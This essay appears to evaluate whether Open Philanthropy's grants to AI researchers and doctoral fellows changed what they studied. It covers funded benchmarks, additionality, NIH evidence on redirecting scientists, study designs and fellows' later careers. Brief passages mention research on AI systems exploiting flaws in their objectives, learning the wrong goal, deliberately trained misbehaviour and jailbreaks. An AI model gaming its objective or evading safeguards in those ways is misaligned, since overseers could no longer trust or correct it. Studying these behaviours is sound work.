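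The work was weakest on the second criterion, Open Philanthropy's request for at least one task that would take a human expert several hours. Xu and colleagues did not measure human performance, so the paper does not show whether any task qualifies. They said their tasks were fairly straightforward because a program had to be able to grade them. Open Philanthropy had said it would accept expensive, subjective grading and as few as ten or twenty tasks if that allowed harder ones. Xu and colleagues instead built 175 tasks, graded mostly automatically, in an environment that anyone can reproduce.

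For the third, they divided each task into checkpoints worth points, and scored it as

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

The scale is less gradual than it looks, because an agent scores 0.4 for earning four of five points and 1 for earning all five. The best agent completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged a score of 39.3%, which implies that it earned about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it failed.

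The paper gives the critic only limited support. Nearly all the tests used OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin), so Neubig's company learned from the benchmark where its product failed, such as when the agent could not close a welcome message. But the call required results from at least one existing or new agent, and Xu and colleagues used versions of OpenHands that were already available and also tested a rival agent. Nothing in the paper indicates that the grant paid for building a better agent.

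The aim remains doubtful. Xu and colleagues based their argument on AI's effect on jobs, which Open Philanthropy had included, since one of the abilities it wanted to forecast was replacing people in large professions. In its 2025 call, the funder acknowledged that the earlier one "did not focus solely" on abilities relevant to global catastrophe. It now preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, for example a test of hacking over a test of general coding. By that standard, Cybench was a better use of the money than either of the disputed benchmarks.

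#### What Princeton delivered

It is harder to say what the Princeton grant paid for. Narasimhan's group already had a well-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software. According to Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*, the award came in May 2024. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which Narasimhan co-wrote, appeared that October and extends SWE-bench to software with visual elements. The paper fits the grant's aim, but work published five months after an award may have started before it, and a match of topic and date doesn't establish who paid for the work.

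Two later papers credit Open Philanthropy. *CodeClash* (2025) is another software-engineering benchmark and would fit the aim well. *SWE-smith* (2025) is about producing more training data for software agents. Both also credit the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and thank a Princeton research centre for paying for access to commercial models. But they thank Narasimhan only for discussions, and neither identifies the Open Philanthropy grant it used.

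*SWE-smith* matters most for the dispute. If the Princeton grant paid for it, then money for a benchmark went to making agents more capable, which the critic feared and Open Philanthropy had ruled out. If another grant paid for it, the paper has no bearing on whether Narasimhan kept to the terms, though the critic could still ask why Open Philanthropy funded it. Princeton or the funder could settle this by naming the grant.

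## What would have been done without the grant

Additionality is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. A paper can serve the grant's aim, bear on catastrophic risk and credit the funder even if the lab would have written the same paper without the grant.

Suppose a lab receives $400,000 and publishes a good paper on detecting deception in language models. If the funder had said no, a government agency might have paid for the same project, or the professor might have paid for it from the lab's general funds. The whole field might also have been turning to the subject, and the lab would have written the paper a year later. In that case, the grant made the paper appear a year earlier, which could matter a lot if dangerous systems arrive soon but is worth less than the paper itself.

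### A funder's estimate of its own effect

Open Philanthropy once publicly tried to work out what would have been done without its grant. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a competition for AI safety grants with about $6 million from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 applicants entered. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and the institute funded 37 projects.

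In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy thought the extra projects were very unlikely to get money from the competition without its grant, because Musk had capped his contribution. It thought some of them would probably have found another funder, though it was far from clear that most would. The chance that some would have been funded anyway didn't worry it much, partly because it also wanted to spare talented applicants a discouraging rejection.

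In its April 2017 review, Open Philanthropy tried to identify the projects that depended on its money. About eight of the 37 had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. If all eight depended on the money, they cost about $148,000 each. But the institute might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants, in which case part of Open Philanthropy's money in effect increased other projects' budgets.

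The funder also influenced who won. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy thought the ten would probably have been eliminated without him, so it largely credited those four grants to its own involvement. However, those grants presumably used money that other applicants would have received, and the review doesn't compare the four projects with those they displaced.

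The competition would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy's grant, so Open Philanthropy called its marginal effect on the wider benefits "probably relatively small". The institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the competition. Open Philanthropy supplied about 16.5% of the money, and dividing credit by funding would give it about seven of those papers. A better figure would be the number of papers from the eight projects, which the review doesn't give.

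How much difference a grant made also varied with the type of recipient. Dewey identified nine promising projects that seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. Eight other grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Open Philanthropy thought these people were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. A particular grant may therefore matter less to the work of people who are already strongly motivated to work on safety.

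These are the funder's own judgements, and it had not evaluated the projects in depth. Still, it had become somewhat more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. It published this concern in the same year that it made its first large grants to Liang and Bengio.

### Academics who were contributing anyway

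Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that academics in neighbouring areas contribute a lot to the safety of advanced AI without any special funding. He thought their contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as that of researchers who work on the problem deliberately.

Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. He then estimated how much of their work was relevant:

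relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that advances capabilities, and S is the share that studies the safety of present systems. CS is the share of capabilities research that also makes present systems safer, and SL is the share of research on present safety that also helps with advanced AI. He assumed that a unit of this neighbouring work was 80% less effective than a unit of dedicated work.

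With invented values of 80% for C, 5% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.9%. That is equivalent to 810 of 90,000 academics, or 162 after the discount. For comparison, a review of safety research that Leech cited covered about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019, most of them in or close to the dedicated community. But both terms of the formula contain SL, which nobody has measured. If SL is 1% instead of 10%, the 162 people become 16. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* left mainstream computer science out of its totals because such work was "much harder to assess for relevance".

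Leech acknowledged that his estimates were extremely uncertain. After reading the comments on his post, he concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

A commenter named Buck gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will seldom help with its core problems. He guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the invented example, that would raise the discount from 80% to about 94%. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and Buck named two by dedicated researchers from a single year that seemed more important. Leech replied that he had listed only the ones he had happened to find.

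Another commenter gave a more specific reason for doubt. Formal methods can prove that a program meets a specification, but nobody knows how to specify "doesn't manipulate us". Until someone does, academics could prove many theorems about neural networks without making an advanced system much safer. A further comment made the more general point that if safety requires both robustness and alignment, a huge academic effort on robustness can't make up for neglect of alignment.

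One commenter, who was helping to introduce AI models into hospital radiology clinics, thought that much of the safety research Open Philanthropy supported was not neglected, because companies already had strong commercial reasons to fix models that fail on unusual scans.

Leech's argument therefore both strengthens and weakens the case for academic grants. If he is right, ordinary robustness and transparency papers are worth more to safety than critics think, but universities and governments will pay for many of them anyway. That seems even more likely now that most safety papers at the main conferences have no link to a tracked funder.

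On Leech's figures, a year of neighbouring research is worth 0.2 years of dedicated research. A grant adds nothing if it pays a professor to continue neighbouring research that another funder would have supported. If it moves the professor to dedicated research for a year, it adds 0.8 years. One commenter thought the discount for researchers who don't have the risk in mind could be as high as 98%, in which case the move adds 0.98 years. So even a tenfold disagreement about the value of neighbouring research makes little difference to the estimated value of moving someone to dedicated research.

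### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The most detailed evidence on whether money can change what scientists study comes from American medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also issues calls for research on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each call.

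Myers paired about 140,000 potential applicants with the calls they could have entered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. For each pair, he measured how similar the call was to the scientist's earlier papers and recorded whether the scientist applied. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. He then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with similarity and with money, allowing for the competition a scientist would expect. Comparing the two effects shows how much extra money would make up for a call being further from a scientist's usual work.

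Moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a lot of money for a small change in topic. In the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Working next on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, instead of a dengue vaccine tested in monkeys, is a change of about one standard deviation.

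Most applications came from scientists already close to the subject. American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity increased the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. A safety funder that publishes a list of topics should expect the same, and many of its applicants will be labs that need to change very little.

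*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), also by Myers, compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost.

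#### Whether machine learning is different

Changing topic probably costs less in machine learning than in biomedicine. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical lab equipment often cost more than $100,000, whereas a machine-learning lab can usually study a new problem on the computers it already has. NIH staff also told him that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in subjects with few active grants. Scientists may find those subjects less attractive, in which case funders would have to offer more money to get them to switch. AI safety may have been such a subject in 2017, but it is much less so now.

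Some obstacles to changing research topics don't depend on equipment. Professors have spent years learning one subject, have preferences about what to study, and care what their colleagues think. Myers cites research which found that when a prominent scientist dies unexpectedly, people from neighbouring fields move into that scientist's field. Money alone may not overcome such social barriers, which gives some support to Open Philanthropy's hope that respected professors would make safety research more acceptable.

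I would therefore not apply the NIH prices to machine learning, but the finding that scientists mostly apply for grants on topics they already study seems likely to hold. The ease of changing topic also makes a grant's effect harder to detect. Several of Open Philanthropy's robustness grantees later worked on language models, but so did much of the field.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered academics in a nationally representative survey a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen features and asked how it would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both reduced their focus on speed. If academics behave as they said they would, a four-year grant to a tenured professor is better suited to a risky change of direction than a two-year grant to one without tenure.

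Myers knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change their lab's focus. The $25,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Liang to think through his 2017 application came fairly close.

### Comparing funded labs with matched labs

To estimate the effect of safety grants, an evaluator could match each funded lab with an unfunded one that looked similar beforehand, with about the same size, subjects and publication record. Experts who don't know which labs received money then rate papers from both groups, before and after the grants. Here is an invented example:

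| | Relevant papers before | Relevant papers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded labs | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Matched labs | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| Difference | | | 8 points |

The matched labs show how much the relevant share of papers would have risen without the grants. Subtracting that rise from the funded labs' rise leaves an effect of 8 percentage points. Of every 50 papers the funded labs published after the grants, 15 were relevant. Without the grants, 11 would have been relevant, so the grants added 4.

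If the grants cost $1 million in total, each relevant paper appears to cost about $67,000, but each one that would not have been produced without the grants cost $250,000. The larger figure is the right one for comparing the grants with other ways of spending the money.

This calculation assumes that the labs would have published 50 papers without the grants. If the grants paid for extra students and the labs would otherwise have published only 40, about 8.8 of those (22%) would have been relevant. In that case, the grants added 6.2 relevant papers, at about $161,000 each.

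The estimate is also very uncertain. With 50 papers in each group and period, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to 28 points. Ruling out an effect of zero would take about 320 papers per group and period, and more in practice because papers from the same lab tend to resemble each other, so an evaluator would have to pool many grants.

Selection is a bigger problem than sample size. Professors who apply for safety money may already be turning towards safety, and funders try to pick exactly those people. The funded labs would have changed faster than the matched ones even without a grant, so the estimate would be too high. Checking that both groups were shifting towards safety at the same rate for several years beforehand helps, but it won't reveal a professor who became interested the month before applying. The estimate could also be too low if a funded lab inspires its neighbours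 to take up safety, as Open Philanthropy wanted, because the matched labs would improve too.

### Applicants near the funding line

An evaluator can reduce the selection problem by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. Both groups wanted to do safety research, and reviewers rated their proposals about equally. Suppose 12 of the 20 labs just above the funding cutoff later publish relevant research, and 8 of the 20 just below it do. The best estimate is that 4 of the 20 funded labs published relevant research because of the grant, although a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

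Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere, but the comparison is still valid because additionality depends on what they do after being turned down, including any research that another funder pays for.

The Future of Life Institute's competition would have been a good case to study. Open Philanthropy's contribution funded about eight more projects, so an evaluator could have compared them with the best proposals that were still rejected. There were too few projects for a firm answer, but even a list of what the rejected applicants did next would have tested the funder's guess that some projects would have found other money.

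This method can't assess the 2017 grants to Liang and Bengio, because Open Philanthropy chose them without a competition. It also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. The strongest applicants may produce better work but also have the best chance of finding another funder, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller.

### Changes of topic within one lab

For a single grant, an evaluator may have only the lab's own history. They can measure how close its papers are to the grant's aim in the years before and after the award. Myers used an algorithm from a medical database that scores two documents as similar if they share topics:

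similarity = sum over topics of (weight in document A × weight in document B)

A topic's weight in a document rises with how often the document mentions it, and falls with the square root of how common the topic is overall. Since the score multiplies the two documents' weights for each shared topic, a topic that is 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much. Two machine-learning papers therefore score only slightly higher for both mentioning neural networks, but much higher if both are about models that hide their abilities.

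Comparing the wording of abstracts is a sensible way to compare medical papers, but a few unusual safety terms in a relabelled abstract would raise the similarity score a lot. It would be more reliable to compare the experiments, such as which models the lab tested and what it measured.

Even a real change of topic may be unrelated to the grant. Myers found that scientists commonly make changes that would cost about $4 million to induce, more than any common NIH grant, so many must do so for their own reasons. A lab's history is more useful when nothing changes. If the lab published the same kind of paper at the same rate before and after the award, it is hard to argue that the money redirected it, though it may have kept the lab going.

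### The data a funder would have to release

An outsider can compare funded labs with matched ones, or follow a single lab, using public papers and grant records. The comparison near the funding line needs information that only the funder has:

- every application in a round, including the rejected ones, with the amount requested
- the reviewers' scores or rankings, the position of the funding line, and any exceptions to it
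- other funding that each applicant had or was seeking
- what staff expected each applicant to do without the grant, written down before the decision

The last item would let an evaluator check the funder's predictions against what rejected applicants actually did.

Publishing all this would embarrass people who were turned down, and Open Philanthropy said in 2015 that it could not share the institute's rejected proposals. But a funder can give outside researchers access in confidence. The NIH helped Myers assemble data on its successful and unsuccessful applicants. IFP, an American think tank that wants government science agencies to run experiments on their own grants, recommends giving evaluators application data, review scores and publication records under agreements that protect privacy.

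Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals would suit such a study well. Every applicant first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, so the funder should have comparable statements of plans from rejected and funded applicants.

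## Influence that paper counts miss

Comparing labs by their relevant papers assumes that the grants were meant to produce papers. A grantee could fairly argue that Open Philanthropy also wanted to train people, make safety research respectable among professors, and give developers and governments useful tools. A lab could do all of this while publishing few papers that an expert would call relevant.

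The reply is a good one, but anyone who makes it has to offer something else to measure. There are three main candidates:

- Careers: where the funded students went and what they work on. The indicator is the share of all funded students whose main work, a few years later, is to understand or reduce catastrophic risk.
- Standing: whether a professor's later research, teaching or public role turned to catastrophic risk. The indicator is a course, a doctoral thesis or a public appointment on the subject that no safety funder paid for.
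- Use: whether developers or government institutes rely on a result. The indicator is a named benchmark or method in a published safety evaluation, with a decision that depended on it.

### Where two classes of fellows went

The careers of students on faculty grants are hard to follow because the grant pages rarely name them. Recipients of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which paid doctoral students directly, are easier to follow. Open Philanthropy lists five classes of fellows, from 2018 to 2022, and the 33 students in the last four classes received about $7.5 million in total.

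Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) describes a class of 10 fellows, chosen from more than 380 applicants and supported with about $2.3 million over five years. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of research. It gave the fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research would help, and planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

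Under a faculty grant, by contrast, the professor picks the students and usually has a large say in what they study, and nobody screens them for an interest in catastrophic risk. A good record for the fellowship would therefore show that Open Philanthropy could pick students well. Students on Liang's or Bengio's grants probably turned to safety less often than the fellows did.

Some public information is available about the later work of all ten 2020 fellows, though several of the biographies are undated and some fellows may have changed jobs since. Two work directly on catastrophic risk. Hendrycks is executive director of the Center for AI Safety, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks*. Ethan Perez leads research on the safety of language models at Anthropic. His forum profile, *Ethan Perez*, lists work on training models to misbehave so that researchers can study them,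 and on classifiers that make a model very resistant to jailbreaks. The jailbreak work is adversarial robustness research on language models instead of image classifiers.

Five others are harder to judge:

- Dami Choi studies what happens inside language models at Transluce, a research organisation, according to Choi, in *Dami Choi*.
- Alex Tamkin is a research scientist at Anthropic, according to FAR.AI's *Alex Tamkin*. The 2025 papers in dblp's *Alex Tamkin* include a study of which economic tasks people do with Claude.
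- Peter Henderson is an assistant professor at Princeton who works on alignment and law, and MATS's *Peter Henderson* lists him as a mentor for newcomers to safety research.
- Leqi Liu is an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin. Liu, in *Liu Leqi*, gives her goal as "controllable machine intelligence that serves humanity safely".
- Stanislav Fort worked at Anthropic and then founded AISLE, which builds AI to find unknown flaws in critical software, according to WebExpo's *Hunting for Zero Days with AI*. Definitions of safety research differ on whether cyber defence counts.

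The remaining three seem to work on other things. Lyle studies why neural networks lose the ability to learn during long training, and works at Google DeepMind. Her 2025 papers listed in ML Anthology's *Lyle, Clare* are mostly about reinforcement learning in general. Cody Coleman runs a company that helps businesses search images and video, according to Masters of Scale's *Cody Coleman*. The only source found on Frances Ding is The Org's *Frances Ding*, a directory entry that lists her at the biotechnology company Genentech. The entry may be out of date, since it also describes her as still working on her PhD.

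| Fellow | Research when chosen in 2020 | Link between later work and catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Safe AI, and models in unfamiliar conditions | Direct |
| Perez | Getting models to answer questions that people cannot | Direct |
| Choi | Faster, more reliable and more interpretable training | Probable |
| Tamkin | Systems that learn without labelled examples | Partial |
| Henderson | Robust decisions, and AI in law and government | Partial |
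| Liu | Inferring what people want from what they do | Partial |
| Fort | Theory of deep learning, and AI for physics | Partial |
| Lyle | Theory of how models generalise | None apparent |
| Coleman | Making machine learning cheaper | None apparent |
| Ding | Reliability and fair social effects | None apparent |

Between two and seven of the ten fellows now do relevant work, depending on how strictly one judges the middle group. The cost for each such fellow is therefore between about $330,000 and $1.15 million. Even $1.15 million seems reasonable for a career of relevant work, if the fellowship led to it.

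The table gives some reason to doubt that the fellowship drew people into safety research. Hendrycks was already working on safe AI when Open Philanthropy chose him, and Perez was already working on a problem close to scalable oversight. The fellowship may have helped them continue, but it didn't introduce them to the subject. Choi is more likely to have changed direction.

#### The 2022 class

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) describes a class of 11 fellows, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $1.84 million. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the fellowships. If all the fellowships cost the same, each cost about $216,000, close to the 2020 figure.

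Public pages give a recent post for four of these fellows, and all four work on safety:

- Adam Gleave co-founded and runs FAR.AI, according to his mentor profile for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on new technologies.
- Erik Jenner joined Google DeepMind's team for the safety of advanced AI in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*.
- Johannes Treutlein has tested alignment methods for weaknesses at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*.
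- Maksym Andriushchenko leads a safety group in Tübingen. ELLIS Institute Tübingen says he joined in September 2025.

ML Anthology's *Laidlaw, Cassidy* lists 2025 papers by a fifth fellow, Cassidy Laidlaw, on how AI systems exploit flaws in their objectives. Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Lauro Langosco di Langosco* lists a 2022 paper by a sixth, Lauro Langosco, on systems that learn the wrong goal, but searches found no current post for Langosco. The searches did not cover Cynthia Chen, Daniel Kunin, Qian Huang, Usman Anwar or Zhijing Jin. At least five of the 11 fellows therefore went on to relevant work, and the number could be much higher.

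This looks better than the 2020 result, but the 2022 class started with more interest in safety. Eight of the 11 descriptions in the 2022 announcement use the language of safety or alignment, while in 2020 only Hendrycks's did. Some of the difference may be due to those words becoming more common, but several of the 2022 fellows had plainly chosen the subject already, including Gleave, who was in the fifth year of his PhD.

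Treutlein's career also shows how a paper count can mislead. He planned to start his doctorate in 2022 and was at Anthropic by 2024. An evaluator counting papers from his university lab would see his move only as the loss of a student.

### Several programmes behind one career

Several organisations can take credit for Treutlein. Open Philanthropy funded his PhD, Future of Life Institute's *Johannes Treutlein* lists him as one of its fellows, and MATS credits its summer 2022 programme with a paper he wrote there. Open Philanthropy has also funded MATS, so it could count him twice without noticing. Choi's route to Transluce was similar, as *Dami Choi CV* lists a six-month fellowship with another programme, Astra, that ended two months before she joined Transluce.

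This kind of overlap is common. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a forum analysis of more than 600 people from nine other fellowships, found that about a fifth had done at least one other fellowship. The author thought people often leave less competitive programmes off their LinkedIn profiles, so the real share may be higher. Adding up the successes each programme reports will count many people more than once.

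Faculty grants make credit even harder to assign. Laidlaw's advisers included Dragan, and Huang's included Liang. Perez had worked at Bengio's institute in Montreal before his PhD, and Henderson had written his master's thesis under Joelle Pineau, who shared the 2017 Mila grant. Open Philanthropy had hoped for careers like these, but no public evidence connects either man's later interests to the Mila grant, and Henderson's thesis was about making experiments reproducible. Asking them would be the easiest way to find out.

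### Professors who turned to catastrophic risk

A count of a lab's papers misses changes in its professor's standing, and Bengio is the obvious example. He chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on AI risks, and Andriushchenko led one of its chapters, according to Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko*. Dragan became director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Bengio and Dragan, two of the professors Open Philanthropy backed in 2017, have ended up with some of the most influential safety roles in the field.

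The timing is less favourable to the grants. Bengio turned publicly to catastrophic risk in 2023, about two years after his first grant was due to end and a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Years of conversation with safety researchers may have prepared him for it, or he may have been alarmed by what the new models could do. Dragan had proposed to study robots with the wrong objective before she received any money, so the grant supported an interest she already had.

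Many professors without such grants also became interested around then. In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam reported that one faculty member wanted to design a course that included scalable oversight and four more were starting to learn about existential risk. The student attributed this to public interest in AI. An evaluator who sees a funded professor start a similar course should therefore check how many unfunded professors did the same.

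Students can also influence their professors. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto was one of Choi's advisers when she won her fellowship, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are* now describes him as a leading researcher in AI safety. If funded students drew their advisers into safety research, the fellowship achieved more than its alumni list shows. But sharing a lab doesn't show who influenced whom, and Duvenaud may have influenced Choi instead.

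One commenter on the Amsterdam post couldn't imagine how a student would publish enough on aligning a fully autonomous system to fill a dissertation. A demanding test of the topic's standing would be whether a department now accepts dissertations it would once have discouraged. An evaluator could interview supervisors and examiners, who would know.

Another commenter expected most academic safety research to be flawed or beside the point, but guessed that 0.05% of it could be "absolutely critical". That would be around 22 of the roughly 45,000 safety articles in ETO's total. If the value is that concentrated, neither the average quality of a lab's papers nor the average career matters much. An evaluator would do better to look for the few exceptional results and find out who funded them.

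### Benchmarks that developers and governments use

When developers release a leading model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Government institutes such as the UK's also test some models before release. If a developer or institute relies on a funded lab's benchmark for these tests, the lab has influenced a real safety evaluation, whatever experts think of its papers.

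Cybench, from Liang's group, is the best example among the faculty grants because Coefficient Giving reports that government institutes have used it. Among the fellows, Andriushchenko wrote in his 2026 biography that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and Anthropic (with the UK institute) had used benchmarks he co-wrote. He doesn't name the benchmarks, so a reader can't look them up in a system card, see what they measure, or tell whether he made them during his fellowship. He also held a Google fellowship as a student. The Knight First Amendment Institute's biography of Peter Henderson is even vaguer, crediting him with research that companies and government agencies around the world have used. Such claims are worth following up, but grantees' biographies are promotional.

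The work being used also has to be relevant to safety. Hendrycks's most widely used work is probably GELU, a small mathematical function inside neural networks. His World Economic Forum biography describes it as the default in nearly all of the best models, including BERT and GPT-3. GELU helps models work well and has no particular connection to safety. It also can't be a result of the fellowship, because BERT was already using it in 2018.

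The safety relevance of his benchmarks MMLU and MATH is harder to judge. MMLU (2020) tests general knowledge and MATH (2021) tests mathematics. Both appeared after he won the fellowship. Companies have often cited the scores to show that a new model is better than its rivals. The scores also let outsiders track how fast AI is improving, which helps somewhat in anticipating danger, but a developer who works to raise them is improving capability.

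Whether a benchmark serves as a measure of danger or as a target depends on how the developer uses it. A developer treats the benchmark as a measure of danger if it decides before testing that a certain score will trigger stronger safeguards, and as a target if it trains on similar tasks and puts the score in its launch announcement. Cybench could easily become a target for a company that sells hacking tools, even one that sells them to defenders. If a system card reports a score but not what the developer would have done had it been higher, an evaluator can't tell which use applies.

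### Choosing the indicators before the award

Critics can reasonably object that these extra aims make it impossible for a grant to fail. If the papers are ordinary, the funder can point to the students, and if the students went on to other work, it can say that the professor now gives talks about safety. Suppose a grant that achieved nothing still has a 30% chance of looking successful on each of four measures: papers, careers, standing and use. If the measures are independent, it has a 76% chance of looking successful on at least one (1 − 0.7⁴).

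The funder should choose the measure and write down a target number when it makes the award. For a grant that supports four students, it might expect two of them to be working mainly on catastrophic risk three years after they graduate. It should count every student the grant paid for, including those who dropped out, and judge them by what they work on instead of by their employer, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ many people to make models more capable. The fellowship set no such standard, and its mandate was so broad that a fellow could have met it by making machine learning cheaper, if they sincerely believed that would improve the world.

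Even with a fixed measure, if a funder picks outstanding people, many of them will become influential. Open Philanthropy chose fewer than 3% of applicants in 2020. Lyle already had a Rhodes scholarship, and Hendrycks has also had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Such people were likely to get good jobs whoever paid for their studies. The fellowship could still have changed what they worked on, because a student with independent money doesn't have to join the adviser's funded projects. That argument is weaker for a student who also has another fellowship.

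Open Philanthropy could test this by finding out what the strongest applicants it rejected are doing now. It rejected more than 370 in 2020, and most of them probably have public profiles, so following up the best 30 would take a few days. The professors chosen in 2017 had no such runners-up, so an evaluator would have to rely on interviews with them and their former students about when and why their views changed, and people tend to remember such changes as neater than they were.
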